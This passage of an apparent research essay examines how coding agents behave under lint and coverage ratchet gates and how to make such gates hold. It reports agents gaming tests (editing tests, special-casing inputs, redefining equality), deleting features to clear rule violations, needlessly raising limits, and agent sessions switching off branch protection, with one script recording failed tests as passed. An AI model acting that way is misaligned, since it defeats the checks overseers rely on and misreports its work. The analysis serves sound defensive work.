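However, if the next 100 annotations resembled this sample, a gate that rejected all of them would be correct for about 34 and wrong for about 66. The split is approximate because the researchers inferred the reasons from the code without asking the developers who wrote it. The Python figures suggest an even higher share of justified suppressions. A team that blocks new directives should therefore expect to approve most of them, and it needs a way to do so without approving everything.

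## What do coding agents do when a gate blocks them?

No published study appears to have measured how coding agents respond to a ratchet. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with failing tests and broken project rules, counts of what agents put into real pull requests, and first-hand accounts by developers.

Coding agents regularly run into failing checks. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) examined 61,837 CI runs triggered by the pull requests of five agents and found that about one in five failed. Devin's runs, which made up most of the total, succeeded 77% of the time, and Copilot's succeeded 93% of the time. A run can fail for reasons unrelated to code quality, and the study didn't cover what the agents did after a failure.

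Gates that require a minimum test coverage for changed lines would probably stop agents more often. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python.

### Tests that no honest change can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the best-known measurement of agents under this kind of pressure. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written task. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require that 7 not be prime. The models can read and edit the tests but are instructed to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so they can pass only by cheating.

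Some altered tests had one wrong expected value, and others had two checks that contradicted each other. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files of a realistic software project, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those with a wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. On short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, it cheated on only 2.9% of those with a wrong value.

The models cheated in four ways:

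- They edited the tests.
- They wrote code that recognised the test's exact input and returned the answer it wanted.
- They counted how often the test had called a function, so that the same input could give a different answer the second time.
- They redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory SWE-bench tests, they edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used all four cheating methods.

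Editing a test is like raising a number in a baseline, because both change what the gate requires. Making the tests read-only prevented the edits and was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, but the other three ways around the tests still worked. Similarly, an agent that can't write to a lint baseline can still add a suppression directive.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions to see what affected cheating on the contradictory tests.

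| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Several attempts with feedback instead of one, SWE-bench tasks | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| An option to stop and call for a human, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call for a human, SWE-bench tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

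The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, and not to write code to fit it. They helped less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 54% with the strict instructions and 66% with looser wording. The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to the two OpenAI models.

The effect of feedback matters for tools like covgate, which let an agent run the gate repeatedly in its own workspace. Repeated attempts raised the average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but they also slightly increased cheating.

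Language models that checked the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

An agent can pass most failing gates honestly, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. But a ratchet sometimes blocks a change that the author has no honest way to fix. This can happen when the author undoes a broken change, as in qntm's case, or when the gate raises a false alarm and forbids new directives. An agent that can't ask for help can then only give up or weaken the gate, so an option to stop looks particularly useful.

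The models in this experiment date from 2025, and newer Claude models already cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested three agents with a different kind of shortcut, such as using a route marked as off limits when the approved one refused a request. A gate blocked and logged the forbidden requests. The agents attempted them in only 5 of 90 steps, and all five attempts came from OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

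### Deleting the code that breaks the rule

An agent can also satisfy a rule by removing the feature that breaks it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured this with current models. Wynter prepared 25 pull requests for ten open-source projects, each adding a small feature with at least one planted defect. Most defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on console output in service code or a requirement that every new command come with a test. Claude Code then worked on each pull request five times with each of three models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, from smallest to largest.

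In one condition, the agent had to review the change by itself and fix any problems. In the others, a commercial checker listed each violation with its location and the goal of the repair. Wynter ran the checker with and without its deletion check, which gives the agent feedback if a file that the pull request added has disappeared.

The table shows the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the defect by deleting or emptying a newly added file, or by undoing a rename that was the sole purpose of the pull request.

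| Model | No checker | Checker without the deletion check | Checker with the deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The middle column is closest to an ordinary lint gate, which requires only that the violations disappear. Agents removed the feature in 14–23% of those runs. The 44 runs for Fable are the most striking figure, but no gate was blocking the agent there, and it decided on its own that the new file was a problem.

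A lint ratchet would accept all of these deletions because they lower the count, and it would then tighten the baseline to match. A ratchet on total coverage would usually accept them too if the deleted file had no tests. Deleting an established feature would probably make its tests fail, but a new feature often has no tests except those in the same pull request.

The simple deletion check prevented most of this, but an agent could still leave the file in place and remove the part that matters. Wynter therefore built the repaired code and checked that it kept its feature. By that stricter measure, the checker, with its specific feedback and deletion check, raised the share of successful repairs from 26% to 69% for Haiku, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet and from 45% to 93% for Fable.

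Wynter's company sells the checker, although a separate program scored the results. The agents also couldn't compile code or run tests, which most agents can do in practice. Both limits make the size of the improvement less certain than the finding that agents delete features.

### Two accounts from developers

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler describes what happened when agents were allowed to loosen some limits. It is an experience report on one application, an internal TypeScript dashboard she rebuilt from scratch with agents. She gave them almost no written guidance on code quality, to see how far feedback from tools would take them.

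Böckeler added instructions for the agent to some of ESLint's messages. For `any`, the agent was to judge whether a proper type was worth the extra clutter. If it decided against one, it could add a suppression directive with a reason. For numerical limits, such as the maximum length of a file, the agent could raise the limit slightly if it thought restructuring was unnecessary or impossible. The rule would then report the code again if it got worse.

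The agents often raised the limit on cyclomatic complexity, which measures the number of separate paths through a function. When Böckeler pushed them, they suggested good ways to restructure the code, so at least some of the increases were avoidable. She didn't see this with any other rule. She later found that the complexity rule had no custom message, so nothing had told the agents that raising its limit should be a rare exception.

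She takes this as a sign that the messages make a difference, which fits the effect of strict instructions in ImpossibleBench. But a function with too many paths may be harder to fix than a file with too many lines. She gives no counts and didn't rerun the same work with the missing message added.

The rules she did enforce had side effects. Limits on file and function length led the agents to break up code in useful ways. But in the user interface, they split components into smaller and smaller pieces and passed values down through the growing chain. Many components ended up with a very large number of properties. A limit on function arguments wouldn't normally catch this, because a component in React, the library she used, receives all its properties as one argument.

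Böckeler also set rules about which folders could use code from which others. The agents broke these rules a handful of times and corrected themselves when they saw the error messages. They also created folders outside the planned structure, so she added a rule that every new file must be in an approved folder. Unlike the developers in the GitNation talk, the agents may not have been trying to get around a gate.

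A developer at the company Imbue tells an anecdote, without figures, in the Hacker News discussion of qntm's post. Imbue has its own ratchet and runs agents in the background to clean up the violations the ratchet lists. An early agent was supposed to remove calls to `expect()`, a Rust function that crashes the program with a message if an operation has failed. It replaced them with `unwrap()`, which also crashes the program but doesn't let the author supply a message. Imbue forbids `unwrap()` too, so the agent changed those calls back to `expect()` and got stuck in a loop.

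Suppose the code has ten calls to `expect()` and none to `unwrap()`, and an agent starts replacing the `expect()` calls with `unwrap()`. With separate limits of 10 and 0, a ratchet would reject the first replacement because the `unwrap()` count rises to 1. With a shared limit of 10, it would accept every replacement because the total never changes. The code would be no safer in either case, because a real fix requires the agent to decide what the program should do when the operation fails.

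The developer nevertheless says that agents have written better code since the company built its workflow around the ratchet. This is the only direct account here of agents working with a ratchet, and it comes from someone who maintains or uses the system and likes it.

### When suppression is a permitted answer

Two research systems let agents suppress findings and measured how well they did it.

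*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that uses GPT-4.1 mini to handle SonarQube warnings in Java projects. The agent first decides whether a warning needs a fix, considering whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose and whether a fix would break something else. If it decides that the warning is a false positive, it adds a `//NOSONAR` comment, which silences every warning on the line, or occasionally an annotation. A final check builds the project, confirms that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests.

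The agent classified 304 of 1,000 warnings as false positives, and 303 of the resulting suppressions passed the final check. One of the researchers then inspected 291 of the 1,000 cases, one for each rule the projects had broken.

| The agent's decision | Cases inspected | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the warning | 191 | 186 (97.4%) |
| Suppress it | 100 | 81 (81.0%) |

Of the 100 suppressions, 19 silenced a warning that deserved a fix. The agent silenced about 9% of the 205 warnings in the sample that deserved one. The final check almost never catches this mistake, because a suppression comment removes the warning without changing how the program runs, so the build and the tests still pass.

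The system can also edit tests that fail after a fix, and this can be the right thing to do. In one project, the agent corrected the line endings in a program's output, and a test that simulated Windows then failed. The test expected the wrong line ending for Windows, so the agent corrected the test too. A gate that blocked every edit to an existing test would have blocked this repair.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add type checking to two private JavaScript codebases totaling 81,000 lines. The type checker initially reported 633 errors, which agents could resolve with a type annotation or suppress with a `@ts-expect-error` comment. Agents weren't supposed to change what the program did, and a tool compared the resulting JavaScript after each edit to warn them if they had. They therefore had to suppress any error caused by a real bug and mark it for a person to review.

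On average over three runs, the agents added 383 suppressions that Pohle counts as necessary and 26 that they could have avoided. In some of the avoidable cases, they silenced an error everywhere a faulty value was used instead of dealing with it once at the source. In total, they added about 65 suppressions for every 100 errors, compared with CodeCureAgent's 30 for every 100 warnings. Much of the difference probably comes from Pohle's ban on changing behaviour, which left agents with no other way to handle real bugs.

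The work took 20 minutes and cost about $25, compared with a full day for an experienced developer. It's a sensible way to create a starting point for a ratchet, but these figures don't measure how often an agent would suppress an error in code it had just written and was free to change.

### Do agents weaken checks more often than people?

There seems to be no direct comparison of how often agents and people add suppression directives or raise baselines. The closest measurement is of `any` in TypeScript. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving changes to types. Agents added an average of 2.16 uses of `any` per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people. Agents also used type assertions and non-null assertions more, both of which override what the type checker has inferred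 about a value.

That ninefold gap probably overstates the difference in habits. The effect size was small (Cohen's *d* of 0.32), so the two groups overlap a great deal. Agents also used about twice as many kinds of advanced type features per pull request, so they may have been writing more code that involved types. Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added.

Reviewers didn't seem to mind the increase in `any`. Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests in this sample and 25.3% of those written by people, although the tasks may have differed. A ratchet on `any` would help by rejecting net increases that reviewers tend to let through.

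The evidence on tests is more favourable to agents. Milanese and colleagues found that pull requests involving agents were less likely to delete or modify existing tests than other pull requests of the same size in the same Java project. Their odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high, depending on the kind of change, and their odds of modifying tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high. If agents routinely deleted tests to get past CI, one would expect higher odds of deletion.

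However, the data cover only merged pull requests, so they leave out any deletions that a reviewer rejected. Deleting a test can also be the right choice. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. Agents might delete fewer tests partly because they leave outdated ones in place. Milanese and colleagues also describe a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst with tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. Those agents were reacting to failures, so they had no sign that a test needed updating when the gate stayed green.

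Agents also rely more on mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program that return prepared answers during a test. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits to tests. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%. Mocks are often legitimate, but a test that replaces too much of the program may still pass when the real parts no longer work together.

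An average over all agents may not describe the one a team uses. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests and found that agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of code quality and later maintenance.

Agents can also change the CI configuration that runs the gate. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) measured how often five agents changed CI configuration in their pull requests. Of 33,580 pull requests, 2,383 (7.1%) did so. Of 711,923 file changes, 7,817 (1.1%) were to CI files. The abstract gives this second share as 3.25%, but that figure covers all 23,161 changes to files in YAML, a format that CI services use for their settings.

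Maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed CI configuration and 71.8% of those that didn't. CI runs succeeded 75.6% of the time for the first group and 74.9% for the second. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code, but a successful run is weak evidence for that, because removing a failing check can also make the run succeed. He didn't examine whether any of the changes weakened a gate, and he counted adding a check the same as deleting one.

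The study also doesn't cover baselines like ESLint's and Perfetto's, which aren't in YAML files. An agent could raise either baseline in every pull request without adding to the 7,817 changes Ghaleb counted.

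## Who may loosen a ratchet, and how do tools built for agents decide?

A team can't forbid every increase in a baseline, because some good changes need one. The common reasons are:

- **A needed exception.** One of Imbue's developers uses a ratchet to discourage interior mutability, a technique in Rust for changing data through a reference that normally allows only reading. Occasionally a feature really does need it.
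- **An upgrade.** A new version of a linter may find faults in old code that the previous version missed. A library upgrade can also push up a measurement. In slides about its quality rules, the small firm Black Flag Design gives the example of a limit that rose from 248,833 to 248,861 after an update to React.
- **An urgent fix.** Undoing a broken change can bring old violations back, as in qntm's case. During an outage, a repair that adds an `any` is usually better than no repair.
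- **A false positive.** The author may have to accept a warning about correct code until somebody fixes the checker.
- **A deletion.** Removing well-tested code can lower total coverage.

A faulty measurement can look like a good reason to loosen a ratchet. Bernstein's maintainers warn against lowering the coverage baseline when a cancelled CI run has produced a partial report, because the next complete run will show the real figure. Lowering the baseline in the meantime would needlessly leave room for coverage to fall.

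If a deletion really lowers coverage, Bernstein's maintainers let the author reduce the stored percentage in the same pull request, with a one-line justification in its description. They call this an "auditable escape hatch" because the version history records who changed the number and when. The record is less useful if an agent commits under a developer's name, because the history then shows the developer's name whether the developer or the agent made the change.

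### Budgets in Imbue's Ratchets

Imbue publishes a command-line tool, Ratchets, designed for use by agents as well as people. It stores a budget, its term for a baseline, for each rule in each region. A region is a directory and everything under it. Here are some budgets from the design document for a rule against Rust's `unwrap()`:

```
[no-unwrap]
"." = 0
"src/legacy" = 15
"src/legacy/parser" = 7
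```

Each file counts towards the closest listed directory above it. The parser's files may contain 7 `unwrap()` calls in total, the other files in `src/legacy` may contain 15, and the rest of the project may contain none. This is looser than ESLint's per-file limit, because a fix in one parser file makes room for a new violation in another, but developers can rename files within a region without changing the baseline.

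Three commands work with these numbers:

- `ratchets check` compares the code with the budgets. If an agent adds an eighth `unwrap()` to the parser, the check fails and lists all eight with their line numbers.
- `ratchets tighten` lowers budgets to the current counts. If the agent had removed two calls instead, the check would pass with a count of 5, but the budget would stay at 7 until somebody ran this command.
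- `ratchets bump` raises a budget. The caller can give a new number or leave it out, in which case the tool stores the number of violations in the code at that moment.

Raising a budget can be a correction, because tightening can set it too low. According to the Ratchets architecture document, if a rule crashes while checking a file, the tool logs a warning and treats the file as having no violations. If somebody ran `tighten` at that point, the new budget would leave out that file's violations, and the next normal check would fail on code that nobody had changed.

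The design document allows agents and automated processes to tighten budgets, but only people may raise them. Anyone who does must justify the increase in the commit message, the note that goes with a saved change.

The tool enforces neither rule. `bump` has options for the rule, the directory and the number, but none for the reason or the caller's identity. The design document calls the justification "a social contract, not enforced by the tool". The newer *ratchets* README describes it as a requirement, but `bump` edits the budget file before there is a commit message to check. An agent can raise the budget by running the command or by editing the file directly.

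The documented safeguard is that every change to a budget appears in the version history, but switching off a rule doesn't change a budget. Black Flag Design similarly requires anyone who raises a limit to give the new value and the reason in the commit message, while anyone may lower a limit without explanation. A script could check that the message contains the new value, but not whether the reason is true.

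An agent may ignore a written ban like this one, as it may any other instruction. *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed*, by Sharma and Garrote, describes a team at Salesforce that asked its agents not to use mocks in tests. The agents complied only some of the time, so the team added a gate that inspected each pull request and failed the build if it found a prohibited pattern. Sharma and Garrote conclude that a prompt is only a request, and that any standard a team cares about belongs in the pipeline. They give no counts, but their experience suggests that agents will obey "never bump" often but not always.

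Imbue applies the same policy to another limit in the tool's own repository, where the tests must finish within 120 seconds. According to the repository's Ratchets testing guide, only people may raise this limit, and an agent that can't meet it should fail its task rather than delete tests. The rule also relies on the agent following instructions, but it gives the agent an acceptable way to stop.

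### A coordinating agent that can refuse

The Imbue developer who uses a ratchet for interior mutability says the coding agents may not raise a count themselves. If a feature requires an exception, they ask the coordinating agent that gave them the task, which can approve or refuse the increase. This contradicts the design document, which bars all agents from raising budgets, but the developer is describing an internal system that may have different rules from the published tool.

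The published repository also has a coordinating agent, though its instructions don't mention budget increases. Ratchets' guide for agents sets up separate roles for coordinating, coding and judging. A coding agent that needs to do a large restructuring it isn't cleared to do must fail the task and send the coordinator a request.

In Ratchets' *Workflow (Coordinator Agent)*, the coordinator hands out one task at a time, and a judging agent reviews the result for correctness and style. If the work fails review, the coordinator discards all of it and starts a fresh coding agent. After four failed attempts, it must ask a person.

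There are good reasons to let an agent ask for an exception. In ImpossibleBench, the option to stop and call for a human made the OpenAI models cheat much less. A request to a coordinator may have a similar effect, since it gives a blocked agent an honest option. It also takes up nobody's time, whereas a person might take hours to answer.

The approval itself is worth less, because the coordinator is also a language model, its job is to get the tasks finished, and it may have only the coding agent's account of why the exception is necessary. It also reviews only the increases that agents request, so the judging agent has to detect any edit a coding agent makes to the budget file without asking. The developer doesn't report how many requests the coordinator refuses, which would be the most useful figure. If it approved nearly all of them, the arrangement would amount to a log of exceptions,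 which still has some value if somebody reads it.

### cleat's three rules

cleat, whose gate on suppression directives came up earlier, takes a stricter approach. Its README sets out three rules that are supposed to make a gate hold against an agent.

**Recorded debt may not get worse.** One of cleat's gates limits functions to a cyclomatic complexity of 8 and a length of 60 lines. If a function already has a complexity of 14 when the team installs cleat, the baseline records the function, and a change that raises its complexity to 15 fails. A plain list of exempt functions, like the D maintainers' lists of exempt files, would let its complexity grow to 40.

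If somebody reduces the function's complexity to 12, cleat prints a note on the developer's machine and fails in CI until the baseline matches, so slack can't build up on the shared branch. Baselines also record where they came from, so tool upgrades don't go unnoticed and reviewers can more easily tell whether an increase came from a new version of the complexity checker or from new code.

In cleat's demonstration with `# type: ignore`, the failure message includes a way to fix the problem but not the command that would add the comment to the baseline. cleat prints that command only where running it can't loosen anything. Perfetto's script happens to work the same way, since it prints the instruction to edit the constant only when the count has fallen.

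The omission doesn't hide much, because cleat copies its own source code into the project, where an agent can find the `--write-baseline` option. But agents often act on the most recent output, and if a message offers two ways to pass, they may take the easier one. Böckeler's experience with the complexity limit, whose message had no custom guidance, suggests that telling the agent the fix is the more important half of the rule.

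**Only a person may change policy.** cleat installs hooks, scripts that the agent's software runs automatically at certain moments. One hook runs before each action and blocks `--write-baseline` and edits to the configuration, baselines and gates. Another runs when the agent tries to finish and gives it any failing gate as its next task.

The README says a local hook "cannot stop whoever holds the keyboard from removing" it, so for a developer working alone, the hook restrains only its owner. The README's suggested command for installing a hook across all projects runs the gate only if the gate script exists and otherwise finishes successfully, so deleting the script would switch the gate off without an error.

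According to the README, the CI layer is the only one an agent can't get around. An optional command writes a CI workflow and a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people who must approve changes to particular files. It also prints the command that makes the check required on the main branch. This protection works only if the agent's account can't approve changes or bypass the rules, so the README recommends giving the agent its own GitHub account with permission only to write code and pull requests.

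By default, cleat installs only the local layer, which provides feedback and some friction but no real barrier. cleat is a small project, and its README has no measurements of how agents behave under the three rules.

### Letting the agent loosen a little

Böckeler's agents could add a suppression directive with a reason, or raise a numerical limit slightly, without asking. The third rule in cleat forbids both unless a person agrees. Böckeler explains her choice in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*. Warnings like the one about `any` don't always deserve a fix, and each new set of rules she turned on produced both irrelevant and important findings. She worries that too much feedback could send an agent into a spiral of over-engineered restructuring. She also found that the agents' exceptions were a good place to start her code review.

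A ban on exceptions may also push agents to disguise violations, which is worse. Sharma and Garrote found that an agent barred from using mocks can write a thin wrapper that works as a mock, and that an agent with a coverage target can add assertions that run lines without testing any logic. A suppression with a stated reason is much easier to review than a disguised violation that passes the gate. If two-thirds of suppressions are justified, as in the Java projects that Liargkovas and colleagues studied, a gate that blocks all of them gives agents many occasions to disguise violations.

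The main problem with Böckeler's practice is that small increases add up. If an agent raises a 300-line file limit by 10% each time it hits the limit, ten increases bring it to about 778 lines. The rule fires again before each increase, which gives ten chances to stop, but the same kind of agent decides every time. Her agents sometimes chose to raise the complexity limit when they could have avoided it.

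Whether to approve exceptions beforehand or review them afterwards depends mostly on who reads them. Böckeler read the exceptions in an application she had built herself with agents. In that situation, reviewing an exception afterwards takes less time than approving it beforehand, because the agent doesn't have to wait. In a team that merges 24 pull requests a day, there may be nobody who reads the exceptions, and the limits will then drift upwards. Under cleat's rules, a change waits if nobody has time to review it, which is annoying but doesn't make the code worse.

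A team could reasonably use both. A slightly long file does little harm, so an agent could have some freedom there, but a new suppression on a security rule should need a person's approval.

### Lowering the requirement on each retry

Bernstein, whose coverage baseline only rises in normal use, also has a feature that lowers requirements on purpose. When an agent's work fails, the default is to run the task again with the same model, the same prompt and the same requirements, and it typically fails in the same way. Bernstein's *Retry budget (criterion-aware)* describes an alternative that relaxes one named requirement on each retry. The operator, meaning the person who starts the run, writes a specification like this:

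```
3 retries, degrade: coverage>tests>style
```

The first retry lowers the coverage requirement by one level, the second lowers the test requirement, and the third lowers the style requirement. Each listed requirement drops at most once and never below its minimum level, so with `2 retries, degrade: coverage`, the first retry lowers coverage and the second runs at that same level. With `0 retries`, the task fails immediately.

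The agent decides none of this. A person chooses the order and the number of retries before any agent starts, and Bernstein rejects a misspelled requirement at that point. In that respect it is stricter than Böckeler's practice. But the person decides without knowing what the agent will write, whereas Böckeler's agents and Imbue's coordinator at least judge a particular piece of code.

The retry budget also rewards failure by easing the requirements after failed attempts, even when the task was possible under the original ones. This matters even if the agent doesn't know about the rule, because weak work that failed the first time may pass the fourth time. The order in the example is also odd, since it relaxes coverage and tests before style. For most programs, an operator would do better to relax style first.

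The documentation doesn't specify how much each level relaxes a gate, which depends on the gate. It describes the levels as part of a run and doesn't mention the stored coverage baseline, so the relaxation appears to be temporary. However, code merged under it stays in the codebase.

The Ratchets workflow also allows repeated attempts, but it keeps the same requirements and discards the failed code each time. After the fourth failure, a person has to decide whether the task, the agent or the requirement is the problem. The retry budget is designed to save that person's time, which may be worth doing for a prototype. Asking a person seems better for code that a team has to maintain, especially since an agent that keeps failing may have found a requirement that can't be met without cheating.

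### Merging two baselines

A baseline can also end up wrong when nobody has decided to loosen anything. When two branches both change a budget, Ratchets keeps the smaller number, using a merge driver, a small program that Git runs to combine two versions of a file. This "minimum wins" rule ensures that a merge never produces a budget higher than either branch had, but the smaller number is often not the number of violations in the merged code.

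The table shows three merges, assuming that the branches touch different violations.

| Before | One branch | Other branch | Merged budget | Merged count | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 15, count 15 | Removes 3, tightens to 12 | Removes 2, tightens to 13 | 12 | 10 | Passes with slack of 2 |
| Budget 15, count 13 | Tightens to 13 | Adds 2, keeps 15 | 13 | 15 | Fails |
| Budget 15, count 15 | Adds 2, a person approves 17 | Removes 1, tightens to 14 | 14 | 16 | Fails |

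When both branches remove violations, the merge leaves slack, as in the earlier example with baselines of 95 and 97.

When one branch tightens the budget and another uses the room left under the old one, both pass on their own but the merged code fails. This happens with or without a merge driver, because only one branch changed the budget file and Git takes that version.

The merge discards a person's approval of an increase, so the team has to approve the increase again even though the reason for it hasn't changed.

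The driver reads the budget from the point where the branches split, but doesn't use it in the calculation. Adding the two branches' budgets and subtracting the original would give the correct budgets of 10 (12 + 13 − 15) for the merge with two sets of fixes and 16 (17 + 14 − 15) for the merge with the approved increase. But the result would be too low if both branches had fixed some of the same violations. For example, if the 2 violations fixed in one branch were among the 3 fixed in the other, the merged code would contain 12 violations, but the formula would still give 10. Taking the minimum never sets the budget too low when both branches only remove violations.

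Exceptions for new directories are particularly easy to lose. In the design document's example, a custom rule has a budget of 5 in `src/experimental` and 0 everywhere else. Suppose one branch adds that entry and the other edits a different budget. According to the architecture document, the driver fills in a missing entry with the number inherited from the parent directory, which is 0. The driver then keeps the smaller of 5 and 0, so the exception disappears.

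The driver also doesn't always run. According to GitLab's *Git attributes*, GitLab.com doesn't support custom merge drivers, and on other GitLab installations an administrator has to set them up. They run only when there is a non-trivial conflict. Suppose the code has 15 violations and two branches each fix a different two, so both write 13. Git finds the same edit on both sides and keeps 13 without running the driver, but the merged code contains only 11.

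GitHub seems to have the same limitation. Joseph, in *server side custom git merge driver on github azure repos*, asked whether GitHub could run a custom driver when merging pull requests and was told it couldn't. In the GitHub discussion *Pull request conflicts*, users complain that pull requests ignore the repository's merge settings, which local merges follow. Both sources are undated, so GitHub may have changed this since. Without a driver, whoever resolves the conflict picks the number. An agent could choose 12, 13 or the old 15, and the choice would look routine.

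A list of individual violations avoids the arithmetic. If one branch deletes three entries and the other deletes two, a correct merge leaves out all five. Betterer, a tool that ratchets the results of code checks, stores identifiers for individual issues, and its *results file* documentation describes a command that merges two versions of the list. Betterer's developers call the merge "fairly naive". In CI, Betterer fails unless the list matches the code exactly, so a bad merge shows up on the next run.

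Teams that store counts need to test the merged code. Bernstein's *Merge-gate stack* turns on GitHub's strict setting for the main branch, which requires every pull request to be up to date with that branch before it merges. If one branch tightens the stored count to 13 and merges first, the author of a branch that adds two violations has to update, sees 15 violations against the stored 13, and has to remove two.

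If the additions merge first, the developer who tightened the budget has to raise it from 13 back to 15 in their own branch, which loosens nothing compared with the main branch. An agent that is never allowed to use `bump` should restore the main branch's version of the file instead. The strict setting also makes every other open pull request out of date after each merge, so 24 merges a day cause many repeated CI runs.

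The strict setting doesn't remove the slack left when two branches both fix violations. A job that runs `ratchets tighten` on the main branch and opens a pull request with the new numbers would remove it. Bernstein already works this way for coverage, and Imbue's rules allow it because they let an automated process tighten a budget.

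## Does a ratchet make gate-weakening impossible, or only visible?

A ratchet can make it impossible to raise the stored limit, but only under certain conditions. An author can still weaken the gate in other ways without changing the limit. Reviewers can see some of these changes if they look, but others resemble ordinary code.

### The guarantee

A strict ratchet makes the comparison that Perfetto's script lacks, between the new baseline and the old one. As before, *b* is the baseline on the target branch just before a merge, *b′* the baseline that the merge would leave there, and *m* the count in the merged code. The check passes only if:

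- *m* ≤ *b′*, so the code stays within the new limit;
- *b′* ≤ *b*, so the new limit is no looser than the old one.

If every merge into the target branch passes this check and no pull request can alter the check, the baseline on that branch never loosens.

Let *b*₀ be the baseline when the team turns the gate on, and *b*ₙ the baseline after *n* merges. Each merge passed the check, so *b*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *b*ₙ. By induction, *b*ₙ ≤ *b*₀ for every *n*. The count can't exceed the baseline after any merge, so it never exceeds *b*₀ either.

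If a tool stores a limit for each rule in each file, the argument applies to each limit separately, and a missing entry counts as zero. For a coverage ratchet, the inequalities are reversed.

Teams sometimes need to approve increases. If a person approves an increase of *a* for one merge, the check for that merge becomes *b′* ≤ *b* + *a*. By the same induction, the baseline never exceeds *b*₀ plus the sum of all approved increases. A gate that started at 15 and has had approved increases of 2 and 1 can't allow more than 18 violations. If the baseline is 19, somebody has broken one of the conditions.

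### Meeting the conditions

The proof requires comparing each new baseline with the one on the target branch at the moment of the merge, not with an older version of the branch. The Hacker News commenter who wanted to drop qntm's stored number suggested comparing each pull request with the point where its branch split off, but that can let the count rise. Suppose two developers branch from the same code, which has 15 violations. Both remove the same violation, and each adds a different new one. Each branch still has 15 violations, so both pass, but the code has 16 after both merge because it has lost one violation and gained two.

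Testing the merged result prevents this, because the second pull request would have 16 violations against the target branch's 15. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a repository can require every merge to go through a merge queue, which runs the required checks on the merged result. Bernstein's strict setting makes authors update their branches before merging, which has the same effect but requires more repeated runs.

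The pull request also must not be able to alter the check. Ghaleb found that agents edited CI files in 7.1% of their pull requests.

GitHub has a feature for this, but only on its Enterprise Cloud plan. GitHub's *Requiring workflows with Repository Rules is generally available* (2023) describes how an organisation can require the same CI workflow across its repositories and pin it to a particular branch, tag or commit. In the setup instructions from Semgrep, which makes a code scanner, the administrator chooses the repository that holds the workflow. An agent that can write only to the product's repository can't edit a workflow kept in another one. The workflow should also run its own copy of the ratchet script, because an agent could still edit a script taken from the pull request. Semgrep's instructions also include a bypass list, and anyone on it can merge without meeting the requirement.

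The condition that every merge passes the check is easy to break. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through one GitHub account that could also change the protection settings. The gate, which wasn't a ratchet, required a passing test run and an approval from somebody other than the author. Manji used GitHub's records to check whether each merge had met both requirements for the exact version merged.

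Enforcement stayed on from 3 October, and from then on all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by a bot that updates dependencies, met the merge requirements. In the previous five days, only 41 of 59 merges did. Agent sessions had switched protection off around individual merges, many of them during a recorded emergency. In one case, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. On 1 October, with enforcement off, a merge script recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they hadn't.

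A team can audit a ratchet the same way, with less work. If the baseline is a file in the repository, a script can read it at every merge into the target branch and list each increase. Any increase without an approved exception shows that a merge bypassed the check.

Merges into branches other than main don't affect the proof. On 14 October, an agent at Bashi AI merged seven pull requests into one another's working branches in 58 seconds, six of them before tests had started on their final versions. That left a confusing record, but the combined change still had to pass the gate before it reached the main branch.

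### What the count leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the gate's count of places where an enabled rule matches in a covered file and no suppression directive hides the match. Fixing a fault lowers that count, but so does switching off the rule, excluding the file or adding a directive, and the proof holds in all of these cases.

Imbue's tool shows this clearly because it keeps its rules and its limits in separate files. In Ratchets, `ratchets.toml` lists the rules that are on, and `ratchet-counts.toml` stores the budgets. The rule against `unwrap()` has a budget of 15 in `src/legacy` and 7 in `src/legacy/parser`. Suppose a pull request changes one line in `ratchets.toml`:

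```
no-unwrap = false
```

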